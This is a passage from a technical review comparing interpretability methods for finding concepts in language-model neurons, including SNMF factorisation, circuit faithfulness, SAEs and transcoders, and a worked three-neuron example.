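A text rated 1 on both counts would score 1, so even at the best setting, most of the steered texts probably either missed the concept or stopped making sense. In the lowest layer, the main problem was fluency.

The comparison with difference of means also gives SNMF an advantage in the later layers, where GPT-4o-mini wrote each description from the words that the SNMF feature most promotes or suppresses. A feature that promotes certain words then only has to produce text that matches a summary of those words, whereas difference of means has to match the same description using example sentences. Difference of means also averages over every token in a sentence, and most of those tokens have little to do with a concept like the word "resonate". A supervised method trained only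 on the relevant tokens would be a stronger baseline.

The comparison with SAEs is fairer in this respect, because both methods get descriptions of their own features. The researchers checked the ratings by having people judge 50 examples, and the human ratings agreed well with the original ones (a rank correlation of 0.8).

### Neurons shared by the days of the week

Since $Z$ lists the neurons in each feature, Shafran and colleagues could count how many neurons two features share. They generated 200 sentences about units of time and found a feature for each day of the week. All seven features shared a core set of neurons. The Saturday and Sunday features shared additional neurons with each other, as did the features for the five working days. Randomly chosen features shared few neurons with any of the seven.

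In GPT-2 Large, they amplified either the shared neurons or those found only in one day's feature, again after "I think that". The table shows the change in the logits of the seven day names, which are the raw scores the model gives words before converting them into probabilities.

| Amplified neurons | Change for that day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Only in Monday | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
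| Only in Tuesday | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Only in Wednesday | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Only in Thursday | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Only in Friday | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Only in Saturday | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Only in Sunday | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared by all days | +4.7 to +6.0 | |

The shared neurons promote every day of the week, and the rest select a particular day. If the effects are additive, amplifying Monday's whole feature would raise "Monday" by 7.8 and "Tuesday" by 4.9. Scoring neurons one at a time would miss this structure. A search for the best neurons for "Monday" could return mostly shared ones, which don't distinguish one day from another.

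The experiment measured only the names of days, so it does not show whether the shared neurons also promote "January", or nouns in general. The researchers also chose the topic in advance, because earlier work had found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle.

To look for such hierarchies more widely, they factored the feature matrix again into fewer features, using 873 sentences about objects and their parts. In Llama, 46 percent of the words that the narrow features promoted most were also among the top 50 for the broad feature above them, compared with 5 percent for a random broad feature. They conclude that the hierarchy comes from the model, not the factorisation. But the factorisation fits the broad features to reproduce the narrow ones, so the two should overlap considerably anyway, which makes random features a weak baseline.

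### Choices that the activations do not make

Shafran and colleagues set the number of features by hand and used at most 500. More features generally improved concept detection, but in layer 12 of Gemma they made it worse, perhaps because the layer had fewer meaningful concepts. Like clustering, the procedure has no way to determine the right number.

The choice of text also affects which features can be found. For their main experiments, Shafran and colleagues drew 20 concepts from Neuronpedia and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. The factorisation never used these labels, and some of its features concerned other things, such as the word "resonate". But a pattern can appear in the activations only if the text produces it. The features do come from the structure of the activations, as they say, though the model was processing text written about concepts that already had names.

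*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses SNMF to erase a given concept from a model. It factors MLP activations on text about that concept and on neutral text, picks out the features specific to the concept, and edits the weights to remove them. Much like the searches for knowledge neurons, this method looks for features tied to a target chosen in advance.

It is unknown how SNMF would compare with SAEs on millions of tokens and thousands of features. Barez and colleagues, who include Shafran and Geva, describe SNMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations but say that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

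### Circuits made of neurons or of learned features

The case for learned features assumes that single neurons are poor units of analysis. Arora and colleagues think many earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the dimensions of the MLP's output instead of the MLP neurons themselves. They compared both with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, on four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement.

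For each kind, they scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in the number of the subject, kept the highest-scoring units as a circuit, and set all others to their average activations. They tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. If $m$ is the difference in logits between the right and wrong verb form,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

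where "nothing" means that every unit has its average activation. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 3.6 with only the circuit and 0 with nothing, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping the rest. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the preference for the right verb should then disappear.

With integrated gradients as the scoring method, MLP neurons came much closer than output dimensions to matching SAE features, but still needed somewhat larger circuits. RelP, the attribution method used to find the 200-neuron circuit for agreement, closed the remaining gap, so part of SAEs' apparent advantage had come from how researchers scored the neurons. RelP is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. It treats the network's nonlinear operations as fixed at their values on the given sentence, so a single backward pass scores every unit.

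The neurons also have the practical advantage of being the model's own units. An SAE only approximates the activations, and the part it misses has no interpretation. Arora and colleagues let the SAE circuits include this error as an extra unit.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the researchers found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 by hand whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital, which matched groups that other researchers had found in a different model using learned features. Amplifying or suppressing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

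One neuron in layer 23 had a consistent effect across 50 such questions, and changing its activation alone changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of them. Selecting 23 neurons by hand makes it easier to find the groups one expects, but the single-neuron result doesn't depend on the grouping. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily and that researchers need principled ways to cluster the neurons. They regard SNMF as compatible with their approach.

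### A benchmark for causal variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests how well different units isolate a variable the model might use, such as the country a city is in. If a set of units carries only the country, replacing their values with those from a prompt about another city should change the model's answer about the country but not its answers about language or continent.

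The benchmark calls any dimension of a hidden vector a neuron. In most of these tests the vectors came from the residual stream, so the results provide little evidence about MLP neurons. The researchers used labelled examples to select the relevant dimensions or SAE features. They compared both with distributed alignment search, which uses the labels to learn new directions. The table shows the percentage of correct outcomes, averaged over layers.

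| Variable and model | Whole vector | SAE features | Single dimensions | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 48 | 64 | 66 | 75 |
| Country of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 49 | 49 | 53 | 57 |
| Position of the right option in a science question, Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 55 | 69 | 74 |
| Carried digit in an addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 38 | 47 | 54 |

Half of the answers to the questions about cities should stay the same, so an intervention that did nothing would score about 50. Compared with that baseline, none of the methods isolates the country well.

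Averaged over layers, single dimensions beat SAE features in all 16 comparisons of this kind. If only the best layer is counted, SAE features were ahead in three, each by one point. These results are weak evidence that single neurons are meaningful units, because selecting a large set of dimensions can work even if no single dimension means anything, and the learned directions usually did better. Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions are generally better units than single dimensions, but that the directions SAEs learn without labels are often the wrong ones for a given variable.

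Linear directions may not be the best units either. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods that learn nonlinear combinations in a competition based on the benchmark.

### Polysemanticity before and after an autoencoder

If SAEs separate concepts that share neurons, their features should be less polysemantic. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured this in Gemma 2 2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. They, too, define a neuron as a dimension of a layer's hidden state, and they treat parts of speech and news categories as concepts.

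First, they took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept and calculated what share of all the selected units was common to every concept. For four parts of speech in Gemma, the share was about 38 percent for the model's own dimensions, 18 percent for an SAE with 16,000 features, and lower still for an SAE with 65,000. Ranking by average activation probably inflates the first two figures, as it may have for the film reviews in GPT-2.

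Their second measure compares the whole distribution of a unit's activations across $k$ concepts:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H\!\left(\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i\right) - \tfrac{1}{k}\sum_i H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

$p_i$ is the distribution of activations on concept $i$, and $H$ is its entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out it is. $D$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. On five datasets, the average $D$ was between 0.31 and 0.41 for Gemma's own dimensions and between 0.45 and 0.71 for the larger SAE.

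Some of this increase may occur because SAE features are rarely active. Fereidouni and colleagues set $D$ to 1 whenever all of a unit's activations belong to a single concept. A feature that is active on only one text in the sample therefore gets a perfect score, whatever it represents.

Their third test is better evidence because it measures an effect on the model. They tried to remove one concept, then took the drop in accuracy on that concept and subtracted the average drop on the others. The most careful intervention multiplies an activation by one minus the probability that it came from the target concept. An activation that is 75 percent likely to come from sports news, for instance, shrinks to a quarter of its value. This intervention developed from the activation-range method that Haider and colleagues had tested on ordinary neurons.

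For news categories, the difference was 34.7 points with Gemma's own dimensions and 60.1 points with the larger SAE. For emotions, the differences were 5.1 and 23.1 points. SAEs did better in 38 of 40 comparisons with this intervention, but in only 19 of 40 when the researchers set the selected units to zero. For parts of speech, zeroing features of the larger SAE reduced accuracy on the target category as much as on the others. SAE features are therefore easier to separate than the model's own dimensions, but many still respond to several concepts.

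### Features that turn out to be neurons

MLP neurons are a harder baseline for learned features to beat, and the evidence that features beat them is mixed. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which covers work on Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic first published in 2024, looked for the MLP neuron most correlated with each SAE feature. For 82 percent of the features, the best correlation was 0.3 or lower. A random sample of features was also significantly easier to interpret than a random sample of neurons.

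Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a much closer relation between features and neurons. A *transcoder* resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Piotrowski compared the weights of features in 13 public transcoders with those of individual MLP neurons. In late layers, more than half of all feature activations came from features whose input and output weights both closely matched those of a single neuron.

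The two findings are compatible. The Claude SAE was trained on the residual stream, which combines the output of all earlier layers, while a transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of one MLP layer. The first study also counts features while the second counts activations, so a minority of frequently active features could account for half of the activations.

Piotrowski also found that only the features matching a neuron corresponded reliably to something in the MLP. The other features varied more between training runs and had moved less from their random starting values. Similar instability had already cast doubt on the hallucination neurons that L1 probes select, and it could also affect SNMF. Shafran and colleagues tried three ways of initialising the factorisation and got similar average scores, but they did not compare the features each one produced.

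## The methods compared on one small example

The studies so far used different models, texts and kinds of neuron, so when two methods disagree, it is hard to tell whether the disagreement comes from the method or the model. In a network of three neurons, we can work out by hand what each method would return and compare it with what the network does.

Suppose the network reads four types of token, each making up a quarter of the text:

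| Token type | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | $x_1 + x_2 - x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Month | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Number word | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It outputs "weekday" when $x_1 + x_2 - x_3$ exceeds 1.5, which happens only on weekdays. Every neuron responds to two types of token, so no neuron responds only to weekdays. But weekdays, months and number words each activate a different pair of neurons.

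### Changing one neuron at a time

Zeroing either neuron 1 or neuron 2 on a weekday lowers the score from 2 to 1, and the network no longer outputs "weekday". Neuron 3 is already at 0 on weekdays, and zeroing it on months and number words raises their score from 0 to 1, which is too little to change the output. A search like that of Lakretz and colleagues, which counts correct answers after each ablation, would find neurons 1 and 2 but miss neuron 3.

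But neuron 3 can change the output, because setting it to 1 on a weekday also lowers the score to 1. Swapping in values from another input, as Vig and colleagues did, can reveal this effect. The table shows the score on a weekday after one neuron takes its value from another type of token. The output changes wherever the score is 1.

| Source of the new value | Neuron 1 swapped | Neuron 2 swapped | Neuron 3 swapped |
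|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Number word | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each contrast selects a different pair of neurons, so a researcher who tried only one contrast would miss the third neuron. Zeroing gives the same result as the contrast with "other" tokens.

Integrated gradients, the attribution method Dai and colleagues use, do the same when applied to the score with a baseline of zero. Since the score is a weighted sum, each neuron's attribution is its activation times its weight, which gives 1, 1 and 0 on a weekday.

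### Ranking neurons with labels

A maximum-margin probe is a linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. For "weekday", its weights are (1, 1, −1), so all three neurons tie in absolute weight. An L1 penalty would not remove neuron 3 either, because keeping weekdays 2 points above every other type without it takes weights of (2, 2, 0), whose absolute values add up to 4 instead of 3.

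The neurons also tie under the difference of means that Antverg and Belinkov use. The average activations are (1, 1, 0) on weekdays and (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) on everything else, so the means differ by 2/3 for each neuron.

A sparse probe like those of Gurnee and colleagues can't separate weekdays perfectly with one neuron, but it can with any two, using $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_3$ or $x_2 - x_3$. Any two are enough because they determine the third, which is on exactly when one of them is on and the other is off. Even a search that is certain to find a best pair could therefore return any of the three pairs, and the pair's perfect score would not show which neurons the network needs.

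### Searching for a formula

Suppose we apply the method of Mu and Andreas with the concepts "weekday", "month" and "number word". Neuron 1 fires on weekdays and number words, so "weekday" has an IoU of 1/2 with it. A formula that holds for every token scores the same, 2/4. The formula "weekday OR number word" scores 1.

If "number word" is missing from the list, the best formula for neuron 1 is "NOT month", which covers weekdays, number words and other tokens and has an IoU of 2/3. Neuron 3 gets "NOT weekday", also with an IoU of 2/3, while neuron 2 still gets a perfect description, "weekday OR month". The two imperfect scores show that something is wrong with the descriptions, but not which concept is missing. Anyone who looked at the tokens that activate neuron 1 would see the number words immediately.

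### Comparing neurons without labels

Neurons 1 and 2 are each on for half the tokens, and both are on for a quarter, as would be expected if they were unrelated. Their correlation is therefore zero, and the same holds for the other pairs. In the correlation clustering of Dalvi and colleagues, the distance between every pair is then 1, so no threshold below 1 produces a group. Any two of the neurons determine the third, but a method that compares them in pairs can't detect this.

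MaxCorr ranks each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in a separately trained network. Suppose this second network has one neuron for weekdays, one for months and one for number words. The highest correlation is about 0.58 for each of neurons 1, 2 and 3, so MaxCorr ranks all three equally.

Bau and colleagues also predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of all the neurons in another model, and ranked neurons with smaller errors higher. In the example, neuron 1 is exactly the sum of the second network's weekday and number-word neurons, so its error is zero. A neuron can therefore rank highly even if the other model spreads the same information over several neurons. In one of their English–Spanish models, word identity explained most of the variance in seven of the ten neurons this method ranked highest, compared with two of the top ten under MinCorr.

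Their method for finding shared directions searches for one direction in each network so that the two correlate as strongly as possible. Here, every direction in the first network has a perfect match in the second. The method would correctly show that the networks contain the same information, but it would not rank the weekday direction above any other.

### Two exact factorisations

A factorisation with three features can reproduce the activations exactly in at least two ways:

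| Features | Neurons per feature | Features active on a weekday, month or number word |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 |

The first solution has one feature for each type of token, including number words, and nobody had to name the types beforehand. The second just returns the original neurons. Both have zero reconstruction error, so we can't use that error to choose between them.

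Sparse autoencoders are trained to keep few features active per token, which selects the first solution. Shafran and colleagues instead limit the number of neurons per feature, which doesn't help here. A limit of one neuron would rule out the token types, and a limit of two would allow both solutions, so the result would depend on their program's starting values.

The network's output is separate evidence for the token types. Adding the weekday feature (1, 1, 0) to the activations raises the score by 2, while adding the month or number-word feature doesn't change it. The output therefore depends on one feature in the first solution and on all three in the second. A steering experiment could detect this difference.

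The probe also matches the first solution. The amount of the weekday feature in any activation vector is $(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)/2$, which uses the same direction as the probe's weights. Neuron 3 is not part of the weekday feature, but without it we can't distinguish that feature from the other two. So a neuron can matter to a probe even if it is inactive whenever the concept is present.

### A more realistic mix of tokens

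Some of these results depend on the equal frequencies. In real text, weekdays, months and number words are much rarer than everything else. Suppose that each makes up 1 percent of the tokens and "other" makes up 97 percent:

| Result | Equal frequencies | 97 percent "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two neurons | 0 | 0.49 |
| Absolute difference of means for neurons 1, 2 and 3 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.02 |
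| Best formula for neuron 1 without "number word" | NOT month (0.67) | weekday (0.50) |

Difference of means now drops neuron 3, because its activation is almost as low on the average token as on weekdays. The formula search now labels neuron 1 a weekday neuron, though half its activations are on number words. Clustering merges all three neurons at a threshold of 0.7 and none at 0.3, so it still can't find the overlapping pairs.

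The effects of zeroing and swapping on each token stay the same, as do the weights of the maximum-margin probe and both exact factorisations.

### What the real methods need and return

Sajjad and colleagues made a similar comparison of neuron methods in 2021. They classify ablation and attribution as not needing labelled data, presumably because neither trains a classifier. But as they describe them, both methods can start from a concept or output class that the researcher chooses, so the table below lists everything a researcher has to supply in the versions discussed here.

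| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Does it test causal effect? | Can it find a concept nobody named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation (Lakretz and colleagues) | A task with right answers and controlled sentences | Single neurons | Yes | No |
| Mediation (Vig and colleagues) | Pairs of prompts and an output to measure | An effect for each neuron | Yes | No |
| Attribution (Dai and colleagues) | A fact, its answer and several prompts | A few neurons | It estimates the effect; zeroing and doubling test it | No |
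| Linear probe (Dalvi and colleagues) | Labelled words | A ranking of neurons | Only with a separate ablation | No |
| Difference of means (Antverg and Belinkov) | Labelled words | A ranking of neurons | Only with a separate intervention | No |
| Sparse probe (Gurnee and colleagues) | Labelled text | A set of at most $k$ neurons | Only with a separate ablation | No |
| Formula search (Mu and Andreas) | A list of concepts and labelled inputs | A formula for each neuron | No | Only combinations of listed concepts |
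| Reading the top texts (Geva and colleagues) | Unlabelled text and a reader | A description of each neuron | No | Yes |
| Cross-model correlation (Bau and colleagues) | Several trained models and unlabelled text | A ranking of neurons or directions | Only with a separate ablation | Yes |
| Correlation clustering (Dalvi and colleagues) | Unlabelled text and a distance threshold | Groups that don't overlap | No | Yes |
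| Factorisation (Shafran and colleagues) | Text, a number of features and a limit on neurons per feature | Weighted groups that can overlap | Only with separate steering | Yes |

"Yes" in the last column means a method can bring such a concept to someone's attention, but a person or a language model still has to work out what the concept is.

### Testing the criticism method by method

Shafran and colleagues object that earlier methods rely on chosen concepts or score neurons individually, but they support this with only three studies, by Lakretz, by Mu and Andreas, and by Dai.

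Both objections apply to all three and to the mediation studies. But the LSTM study depends on a concept because of its test sentences, not because it uses ablation. Sajjad and colleagues point out that one can also zero neurons and measure the model's overall performance, which requires no particular concept.

Only the objection about labels clearly applies to probes. A linear probe fits the weights of all its neurons together, and in the example it finds the correct weekday direction. A researcher loses the information about how the neurons combine only afterwards, by turning (1, 1, −1) into a ranking by absolute weight. Shafran and colleagues seem to accept part of this, since elsewhere in their paper they describe the probing work of Dalvi and of Gurnee as isolating groups of neurons. Both objections apply to difference of means, because it scores each neuron separately.

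The criticism is weakest for clustering, because none of the three cited studies clusters neurons and correlation clustering needs no labels to form its groups. A better objection to correlation clustering is that it compares neurons only in pairs.

Cross-model correlation is an even clearer exception. Bau and colleagues developed it in 2018 because they, too, thought that earlier work relied too much on linguistic labels. Their MaxCorr ranking scores neurons one at a time, but their search for shared directions finds combinations of neurons from activations alone. Shafran and colleagues say this is missing from earlier work, but they don't cite Bau and colleagues' method.

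They do write that earlier approaches "generally" have these faults, and seven of the ten earlier methods in the table start from a concept or contrast that someone chose. The criticism is a fair description of common practice in the field, but it was already familiar, as Sajjad and colleagues had listed the reliance on human-defined concepts and the neglect of interactions between neurons among the field's open problems.

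The same survey described matrix factorisation as a way to find groups of neurons, but noted that someone has to choose the number of groups and that the results apply to a single input sentence. Shafran and colleagues largely removed the second drawback by factoring activations from many sentences at once, but they still had to choose the number of groups.

The results also depend on the choice of text. If the example text contained no number words, neuron 1 would fire only on weekdays and neuron 3 only on months. A factorisation would then need just two features, and neuron 1 would look like a dedicated weekday neuron, which this network doesn't have.
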